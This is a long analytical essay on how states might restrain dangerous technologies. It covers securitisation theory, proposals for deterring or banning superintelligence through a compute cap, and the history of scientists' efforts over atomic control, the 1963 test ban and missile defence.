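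Idealists can answer the bleak result at 2 per cent by pointing out that states deal with each other year after year. A state that cheats gains 0.6 in the first year, but if its rival notices and races from then on, it loses 2.8 in every later year. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for any state that values next year's payoff at more than about 18 per cent of this year's. Experiments on individuals have found a yearly discount rate of 33 per cent, which still leaves next year's payoff with about 75 per cent of its value. The argument holds only if the rival notices the cheating in time and a one-year lead is not enough to win permanently.

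### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In the game, the danger is a given number, but real officials argue over it. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Someone, often a political leader, declares that a threat endangers something valuable, such as the nation. If the relevant audience agrees, the government can take those measures. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, explains that traditional realism treats a threat as an objective fact, whereas in securitisation theory an issue becomes a security issue through the audience's agreement.

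An audience can accept a threat that does not exist. In the review's example, President George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. It also matters which audience is convinced. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but got Parliament's consent, which was enough to go to war.

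The theory is hard to test because researchers have not agreed on how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. Some look for a change in policy, but this is circular if the policy change is also what they want to explain.

Most securitisation concerns a threat to one country, while macrosecuritisation concerns a threat to something larger than a state, such as humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, thought governments needed this wider view. In *Existential security* (2020), he argued that treating a threat to humanity as a matter of national security could make it worse. In the game, for example, officials who ask only who will be stronger leave out the shared loss of 20, so racing always looks better to them.

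Sears proposed "existential security" as an alternative, with the survival of humankind as its goal. Both nation-states and global institutions would pursue it through mutual restraint and resilience, and would plan across generations.

### Why great powers seldom act for humanity

Sears then asked why states so rarely do this. In his doctoral dissertation, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* summarises, he argues that the great powers decide the matter because no world authority can act for humanity. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of a new danger. In one, it threatens everyone, and the great powers should control it together. In the other, the threat is a rival country that may get the technology first. When the second account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the danger itself.

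According to Sears, three things influence which account prevails: whether the balance of power between states is stable, how much domestic power each account's promoters have and what they stand to gain, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. He applies the theory to the failed attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014 onwards.

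Elsewhere Sears proposed counting a country as a great power only if it could destroy humanity. Of the eight leading states he examined, only China, Russia and the United States qualified. If he was right, a few governments could remove much of the danger by agreeing among themselves, although smaller states would still have to accept the terms.

The theory explains why a well-supported warning may fail. Experts who convince a leader that a technology is extremely dangerous can also strengthen the case for racing, because a more dangerous weapon is more frightening in a rival's hands. In the game, such a warning would raise p but also lower the payoff for restraining alone, and the second effect could outweigh the first.

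The evidence for it is thinner, because with three cases and three influences, almost any pattern of results would fit some combination. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to Sears's work, Belfield (2023) also questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention set a binding rule, but one of its most important parties did not change its behaviour to comply.

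A simpler explanation for why states agreed to that treaty and not to atomic control is that American officials saw less military value in germs than in atomic bombs. If racing alone were worth 2.5 in the game instead of 4, a state would have no reason to race against a rival that held back, even if p were zero. States could then agree easily without any concern for humanity. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which the great powers gave up a militarily valuable weapon. Belfield suggests the superpowers' 1972 limits on missile defence, which he considers an excellent example of cooperation between great powers.

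The AI case is a fairer test of the theory than the historical ones because Sears did not know how it would turn out. He defended his dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), a month before the release of ChatGPT and the surge of public warnings that followed. The theory predicts that rivalry between the United States and China would keep those warnings from producing joint restraint. An agreement between the two countries on strict limits while their rivalry was still growing would count against the theory.

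### The danger of speaking for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, admire Sears's work but object that if governments did treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, they might use it to justify almost anything. Someone has to decide what humanity is and what will keep it safe, and in practice this would probably be the most powerful states. Emergency measures in humanity's name could then become tools of "a global security elite".

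They give two main reasons for this fear. The first is that colonial powers claimed to act for civilisation while excluding the people they called savages from it, and liberal states have since justified wars as a defence of human life. The second is that speaking of humanity as a single victim hides that some people create much more of the danger than others, and that some are much more exposed to it.

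The other is the difference between a threat and a risk. An approaching army is a threat, and the emergency ends when it withdraws. A risk is a possibility of future harm, so a government can always find more conditions to control. Hobson and Corry point to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which some future invention might let individuals cause mass destruction. They say this thinking leads to constant surveillance of the whole planet, with police intervening before anyone has done harm.

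Mid-century realists such as Carr and Herz would have shared the first concern raised by critics of securitisation. Carr thought satisfied powers present their interests as universal. A footnote in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* quotes a Yugoslav communist who complained in 1949 that talk of socialist solidarity could hide "the most selfish interests of the great powers".

Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, six months before the article appeared, so he could not reply. But he had already conceded part of the objection in 2020. In reflections that Belfield quotes, Sears asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference". He thought choosing global priorities required a truly global discussion.

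Lewis-Jones, who builds on Sears, offers a way to pursue the same goal without a global sovereign. He thinks existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest, since a nuclear war would destroy them too. But this brings back the old difficulty that each state will judge its own interest. Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves, which makes them hard to give up even when keeping them is dangerous.

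Rita Floyd's work suggests another answer, although it is not a reply to Hobson and Corry. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd sets conditions for exceptional measures. A government may use them if it reasonably expects them to be the best way to deal with a real threat, but it has a duty to use them only after less harmful alternatives have failed. The second condition suits recurring problems better than extinction, because humanity may not survive the failure of those alternatives.

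Hobson and Corry do not compare the harm emergency powers would do with the dangers they are meant to prevent, so they do not show that the powers would be worse. Their argument is most useful for testing particular proposals. An agreement that limits and inspects all its members, including the most powerful, is less open to abuse than one that the most powerful members only enforce on others.

### Two doctrines for advanced AI

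Realists and idealists have both proposed ways to deal with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage or lose control of the system, and that its rivals would tolerate neither. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Because each state knows this, it has less reason to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

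This proposal is realist because it relies on fear of rivals and needs no world authority. In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing. At 2 per cent, an expected penalty above 0.6 would deter a state from racing if its rival held back. If the rival was already racing, the penalty would have to exceed 2.6. Deterrence could therefore work where persuasion and verification both fail. Two governments would not need to agree on whether AI might escape human control, as long as each feared the other's victory.

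Its weakest point is the need to recognise a dangerous project in time. Nuclear deterrence requires a response only after an attack, which is unmistakable once the missiles land. Sabotage has to come before the feared event, based on what spies believe is happening inside a building. As with experts' warnings, most alarms can be false when real dangers are rare. If a bid for dominance were under way in 5 per cent of years, and spies were as accurate as the experts in the earlier example, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and the response to each might be an attack on a nuclear power.

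The security dilemma makes this worse. A country that fears sabotage will want to bury its data centres, scatter them or keep them secret, and its rivals may take these precautions as signs of a bid for dominance. Those rivals would then have a reason to strike before the defences were complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states agree on which projects are acceptable, make clear how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the danger, but they require much of the cooperation that the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

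Advocates of a treaty would start with cooperation between states. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, calls for a twenty-year ban on superintelligence. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a fuller text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Inspectors would track specialised AI chips and check how their owners use them. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

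This would suit the middle range of the game, where two states are willing to stop if each can be sure the other will stop too. It also has an advantage over atomic control, because training the largest AI systems takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is harder to hide than a bomb.

The best objection to a cap on computing is that this advantage may not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten in a decade. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller computers in more places. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that technical advances could undermine their agreement, which is partly why they would restrict research as well. But policing research means monitoring what scientists write and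 discuss, which is close to the open-ended control that Hobson and Corry fear.

Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Most of the chips would be in countries whose governments believe that AI will determine which of them is stronger, and a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent would gain by cheating even under perfect inspection. The treaty would need penalties to keep such a government compliant, and penalties against a great power might be hard to distinguish from the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

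Inspection would help under either the realist or the idealist view. If the United States and China could inspect each other's largest data centres, a treaty would be easier to verify, and a government considering sabotage would be less likely to act on a false alarm. The two countries could begin by verifying how many of these data centres each has, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. However, each would have to let the other's officials into some of its most valuable facilities, and a visit that reassured one side about safety could also help it steal the technology or plan an attack.

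## The atomic scientists' appeals to leaders, 1944 to 1950

Inspection and treaty limits were among the first ideas for controlling nuclear weapons. Scientists working on the atomic bomb proposed them to the leaders of Britain and the United States in 1944, a year before the first test, and kept advocating them until 1950. They understood the weapon better than anyone in government, and a few could get a meeting with a president or prime minister.

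### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the Anglo-American bomb project, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July, he warned of a postwar arms race and argued that only international control could prevent it. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project while the three countries were still allies, because early talks might create the trust that control would need. He did not explain how inspection would work or what would become of the factories and the bombs.

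Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his verdict that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left believing that he had made an impression. Bohr later recalled "a long conversation" (*Open Letter to the United Nations*, Atomic Archive), but Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded Roosevelt saying in September that he had seen Bohr "for a short time". Roosevelt was worried about security. He wanted to know whether officials trusted Bohr, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had pressed him to see Bohr, knew about the bomb.

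By then Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) had already rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. They did so in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, made at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park on 18 or 19 September, which also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.) Hardly anyone knew of this agreement. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill sent him a photograph of it.

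Bush, who ran American wartime research, had only a vague idea of what Bohr wanted. He wrote that he thought Bohr's ideas included threatening Germany with the bomb and keeping the peace through Anglo-American control of it, nearly the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Bush himself feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but he did not say so because Churchill's scientific adviser was present. The next day he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to leak its main secrets, according to the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). In another memorandum two days later, also in the Atomic Archive, Bush told his colleague James Conant that he was "appalled" at how little the president had thought the matter through.

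Bohr's warning reached both Roosevelt and Churchill, who treated it mainly as a security problem. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so telling Stalin about it would have revealed less than Churchill supposed. Nobody knows whether telling him would have built any trust.

### Szilard and Byrnes

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in Chicago, had pressed the US government in 1939 to start an atomic programme. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb might leave the United States less safe, since an enemy could smuggle bombs across its long coastline and hide them in its cities. Albert Einstein wrote to the president to get Szilard an appointment. The letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on 12 April, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002).

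Szilard then tried to see President Truman but got a meeting instead with James Byrnes, Truman's choice for the next Secretary of State. In a 1960 interview, Szilard recalled that Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought that the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard is the only source for this, but it fits what Byrnes did next. On 1 June Byrnes recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, agreed. Byers reports that historians believe Truman made the decision later that day, after talking to Byrnes.

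Szilard had argued his case to one of the most influential men in Washington shortly before the decision. Both men were thinking about the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about how Stalin would react to the bomb, a question on which a physicist had no special authority.

Byrnes had come to support international control by December 1945, when he took a version of a plan by Bush to a conference in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the change to his experience in negotiations, where he had found that the bomb was not winning him concessions from the Soviets.

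### The Franck Report and the scientists who disagreed

Seven Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report in June 1945 to persuade officials, including those who did not share their hopes. The report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic science and the Soviet Union would probably find uranium on its own territory. It also argued that having more bombs than a rival would not prevent a surprise attack, and that America's crowded cities made it an easier target than Russia.

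Franck and colleagues concluded that bombing Japan without warning was unwise whether or not international control of nuclear weapons was possible. If it was possible, the attack would destroy the trust that control required. If not, the attack would start the arms race early, even though the United States could gain by delaying it and building up its lead. In that case, even a harmless demonstration on a barren island might be a mistake.

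The Franck Report was less convincing about Soviet intentions. It said that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement to avoid nuclear war, but gave little evidence that Stalin wanted such an agreement. It also did not estimate how many people would die if the war continued without the bomb.

James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, and Franck left it with an assistant. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save. This was unfair, since the report said that the loss of international confidence might outweigh "the saving of American lives", though only in part of a sentence.

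Compton also sat on the scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. On 16 June the panel reported that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". An official who wanted to follow scientists' advice would have had to choose between Franck's group and four of the most eminent physicists in the country. In any case, the Interim Committee had made its recommendation ten days before Franck's group finished writing.

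Szilard tried once more on 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman to publish the terms of surrender and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. They did not rule out its use. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard had also wanted to show that many of the bomb's makers opposed its use on moral grounds, and the petition succeeded in recording their opposition.

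### A partial success in Congress

After Hiroshima, the scientists no longer had to rely on secret memoranda. In October 1945 Congress began considering the May-Johnson bill, which the military backed and which would have given the military a large role in domestic atomic energy. Over the next three months, about thirty scientists went to Washington to give interviews, make speeches and lobby for civilian control. They opposed the bill even though Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer, who were among the government's most senior scientific advisers, supported it.

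The younger scientists largely got the civilian control they wanted. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy and gave the military only an advisory role. The act is the best evidence from these years that the scientists changed a policy, because the bill Congress first took up would have led to a different result. But liberal politicians also wanted civilian control, and nobody can say how much each group contributed.

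The act also went against the scientists' long-standing argument for open exchange. It prohibited sharing even industrial atomic knowledge with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 had made the public more anxious about secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American scientists spent far more energy that year on civilian control than on analysing their government's plans for international control. Civilian management did not slow the production of weapons either. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

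### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan and Baruch's changes

Oppenheimer did most of the work on the first detailed American plan for international control. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led the consultants. Oppenheimer taught the others atomic physics and drafted much of their report.

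In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues rejected relying on a simple promise not to build bombs in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They also doubted that inspection alone would be enough. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one worry was that officials might not know enough to recognise a new threat. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and any plant that could make material for bombs, and do its own research. Governments could run only safer facilities, such as power stations.

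The plan's main protection was early warning. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize one of the authority's plants, and everyone would notice. Wu recounts how one member of the group explained this with an imaginary country, Ruritania. Its ruler sends soldiers to expel the international staff, but needs about a year to make a bomb. Other countries have time to go to war with conventional weapons and destroy the plant. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

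Power stations were the weak point, because a network of them would give a government a head start on a bomb and shorten the warning. Oppenheimer hoped to prevent this by "denaturing" their fuel, which meant mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium that would make it useless in a bomb. Franck's group had mentioned the same idea nine months earlier. But Groves and some scientists soon objected, correctly, that the method was impractical. The consultants had themselves admitted that a country could remove the added material with enough effort.

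Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and made important changes to it. Oppenheimer had little chance to stop him, because he had offended Truman in October 1945 by saying he had blood on his own hands. Truman later called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan five days later.

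| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority owns them | Private companies may run them under international supervision | No international ownership |
| Punishing violators | Not specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Each country uses its own laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Unclear | The United States gives them up once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months |

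Baruch thought a warning was of little use without a guaranteed punishment. He feared the expected year of warning might be only three months, too short for a long debate in the UN Security Council. He also did not want the Soviet Union to use its veto to protect itself or an ally. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed writing penalties into the plan. The United States had itself insisted on keeping a veto when it helped design the Security Council, partly because it did not want other countries to send its troops to war.

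The argument over the veto mattered less than Baruch believed. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would have to decide whether to fight it, and no United Nations vote could stop them from fighting. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made this point at the time. Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, which was a large concession to demand from the Soviet Union and would have added almost nothing to American security.

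The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, America's ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that other countries were not building them.

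In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A control system without the Soviet Union would have been pointless, so its abstention effectively blocked the plan. The talks dragged on until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Whether any terms would have worked

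Wu puts much of the blame on how the United States negotiated. She argues that it relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. In 1947, for example, Soviet negotiators suggested that a control body could make some decisions by majority vote. The suggestion might have moved the argument away from the Security Council's veto, but the Americans did not explore it.

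Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed under almost any terms. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's changes cannot have caused that decision. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. American support was weak too. In a September 1945 poll, about 70 per cent of the public opposed sharing the secret with other countries.

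The argument that full international control was impossible is stronger, though it has gaps. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and Gromyko was speaking long after the event. The United States also never offered terms that required equal concessions from both sides, so Stalin never had to refuse them. Smaller steps may have been more realistic. Bush's plan of November 1945 would have started with an exchange of basic science, then added inspection, and dealt with the bombs last. Governments could have tried the first step without agreeing on the others, although Stalin mainly saw scientific exchange as a way to learn American secrets.

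Neither government seems to have been very afraid of an arms race. In the previous section's game, two states that see little shared danger will race even if they can inspect each other perfectly. Stalin expected to catch up, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. Groves encouraged the American officials by insisting that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and skilled industry. Franck's group had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

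The scientists' forecast was better, but Groves was more persuasive because people assumed he had seen the most secret information. His secrecy rules also made it harder for dissenting scientists to challenge him. American complacency therefore came partly from underestimating the danger rather than neglecting it, and officials contributed to this mistake by restricting who could debate the danger.

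### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led some scientists to call for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The question went to the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that the 1946 act had created. Oppenheimer chaired it and Conant was a member. Both had supported using the atomic bomb on Japan, but in October 1949 they and their colleagues unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

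According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, which draws on a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, committee members thought that holding back would show that the United States sincerely wanted to end the arms race. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued instead that the race would continue until the United States and the Soviet Union settled their political differences, so American restraint would achieve little.

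On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. We cannot tell whether Stalin would have matched American restraint. The committee could not promise that he would, and few presidents would have taken that risk months after a Soviet atomic test had surprised them.

### Whether only the decision-maker counts

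Bohr and Szilard had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, and still failed. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from this that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably must be the person who makes them. In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Langosco (2022) accepts the weaker claim that would-be advisers need to understand the institutions they are trying to influence, but is not fully convinced by the stronger one.

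The hydrogen bomb decision supports the strong version. In 1949 the government directly asked an official committee of scientists for its advice, and the president overruled the committee even though its answer was unanimous. Bush's experience in 1944 also supports it. He had a senior post and regular access to the president, but he learned about the talks with Churchill only afterwards.

But the people who held power did not reliably succeed either, and almost no one would meet that standard. In September 1945 Stimson proposed approaching the Soviet Union about atomic control, and some of his colleagues took his memorandum to mean that he wanted to give Stalin the bomb. Truman gave Baruch authority over policy and soon regretted it. Even a president wholly devoted to international control would have needed Stalin's agreement.

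Outsiders can change some government decisions. The scientists who lobbied Congress in 1945 held no office, but they helped defeat a bill that the army and the government's leading scientific advisers supported. Szilard's 1939 campaign is a weaker example of such influence. He helped interest the government in an atomic bomb, but the full project began only in late 1941, after British scientists had started their own.

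Another possible explanation for these cases is that leaders listened when scientists offered them more power over a rival, as in 1939, and resisted when scientists asked them to give up some of their power, as Bohr did in 1944 and Oppenheimer's committee did in 1949. A realist in international relations would expect this pattern. The 1946 act falls between these cases because it changed who managed the American bomb without requiring the country to give it up.

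Critics of Burja and Lerangis also object that one case cannot support a general law. Bohr, Szilard and Franck appealed to a handful of leaders about a single weapon, mostly within thirteen months and under wartime secrecy. Their failures shared causes, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. The period also ends too early to judge Szilard's influence. He never held high office, but his ideas later shaped arms control through people who did.

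## Scientists in the test ban and missile defence debates

The atomic scientists of the 1940s usually tried to change a leader's mind with a single meeting or memorandum. From the 1950s, scientists instead spent years working out how governments could limit nuclear weapons, and some took government posts where they could use those ideas. They also got to know Soviet scientists, who could make the same case in Moscow. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear testing, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences.

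After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Its members included Hans Bethe, a physicist from the wartime bomb project, and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner had just worked on a government study of defence against nuclear attack. That work convinced him that the United States could not protect its people as long as the Soviet Union kept matching its military effort.

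In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) treats these advisers, along with economists such as Thomas Schelling, as an epistemic community. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories of what one would be like, and this community supplied them. Adler describes it as several factions that shared some common ground against rivals such as strategists planning to fight and win a nuclear war.

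### Fallout and the campaign against testing

In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The wind unexpectedly carried the fallout over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The American government covered up what happened on Rongelap, where many children later developed thyroid tumours. But the boat returned to Japan with its crew suffering from radiation sickness, and one of them died. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) describes the worldwide anger that followed.

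Scientists then found much less visible harm. About half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and slowly came down all over the world. In St Louis, a community project collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. The American chemist Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also warned about radioactive carbon, which they estimated would cause millions of serious illnesses over the thousands of years it takes to decay.

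Much of the harm from the carbon-14 released by nuclear tests was so far in the future that even a 1 per cent discount rate would make it negligible. Strontium-90 was already in the teeth of children whose parents could vote, which probably made it the more persuasive argument for a test ban.

In 1957 Pauling and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures on a petition to end testing in the atmosphere. Three years later, a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists had helped. Sakharov tried to persuade the Soviet leadership from inside. In 1961 he told Nikita Khrushchev that most of the large tests planned were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. That October the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest explosion people have ever made.

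### What the experts settled at Geneva

Governments that wanted to stop testing also had to know whether they could detect secret tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study this. They agreed that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and some ships could probably detect explosions as small as 5 kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a pause in testing that lasted almost three years.

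The technical agreement soon broke down. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Foreign inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two governments could not agree on how many visits to allow. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

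Adler cites Johan Holst's study of the Geneva talks, which noted that the Western experts often expected to persuade the Eastern experts by logical argument. That was reasonable when the question was what a seismograph could detect, but measurements could not settle how many foreign inspectors the Soviet government should accept.

### Why the test ban came in 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than ten months earlier, while Pauling's petition was six years old. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Khrushchev had turned it down. The crisis therefore explains the timing better than anything the scientists did in those years, although the Americans and Soviets had also just finished large series of tests and had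 less need for more.

Testing was a more promising subject for agreement than missiles because the public was worried about fallout and the governments had spent five years working out what they could monitor. They had also already stopped testing once, well before the crisis. The crisis does not explain why the two leaders chose testing, since a confrontation over missiles in Cuba could just as well have led to limits on missiles.

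The experts' work shows more clearly in the treaty's terms than in its date. The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors, and allowed the underground tests that had caused the dispute. The effect of Pauling's petition is harder to isolate because it added to a public alarm that the *Lucky Dragon* had started, and there might have been enough pressure for a treaty without the petition.

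The treaty did much less to slow the development of weapons. Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support. The United States carried out about 700 more tests after the treaty, roughly twice as many as before it. Both governments gave up a kind of testing that endangered their own people but kept the kind they needed to design new warheads. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure, but it is weak evidence that scientists can persuade rivals to give up a military advantage.

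Scientists later helped with the problem of inspection. In October 1985, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that outsiders could check whether the Soviet Union had stopped testing. The following July, American seismologists backed by an environmental group set up a monitoring station near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests and was willing to let the Americans in, which Khrushchev had refused to do on the scale the United States wanted. The station encouraged supporters of a ban in Congress, which suspended American tests in 1992.

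A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. By March 2024, 177 countries had ratified it, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States and China, have done so.

### How a defence can produce more missiles

Scientists who opposed missile defence argued that it would make the arms race worse, even though an interceptor destroys only incoming weapons. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and believes that all of them must be able to reach their targets to deter an attack. Its rival then builds 100 interceptors. Nobody knows how well they will work, so a cautious planner in the first country assumes that each one will stop a warhead and orders 100 more warheads. If the interceptors turn out to work only a fifth of the time, they will stop 20 of the 200 warheads, and the rival will suffer 180 explosions instead of the 100 it would have faced without a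 defence.

A defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. Interceptors that can stop 50 missiles are of little use against 1,000, but they might stop all the missiles a country had left after a surprise attack on its bases. Each side would then have a reason to strike first and to fear that the other was about to do so.

American scientists made this case to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and he came to agree. In January 1967 he brought current and former science advisers to the White House to tell President Johnson that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work. But Johnson was under pressure from Richard Nixon, who said the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence. That September, McNamara had to announce a limited system meant to stop a small Chinese attack. He spent much of the speech on the dangers of building a bigger one.

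Public opposition then succeeded where the advisers had failed. The army planned to put the interceptors in the suburbs of major cities, starting with eight that included Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Each interceptor carried a nuclear warhead about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nearby residents feared an accident. In March 1968, Bethe and another government adviser, Richard Garwin, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could confuse the system's radars with decoys and other tricks. According to von Hippel, the article gave members of Congress a technical case to go with their constituents' complaints.

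After taking office in 1969, Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, but the Senate funded the first two only when his vice president broke a tie. His administration decided to trade the system away in talks with the Soviet Union. The scientists probably could not have achieved this without the angry suburban residents. On their own, the residents might only have got the missiles moved, since that removed their main complaint. Von Hippel has campaigned for arms control himself, but he also concludes that scientists have succeeded when the public was interested.

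### How the argument reached Moscow

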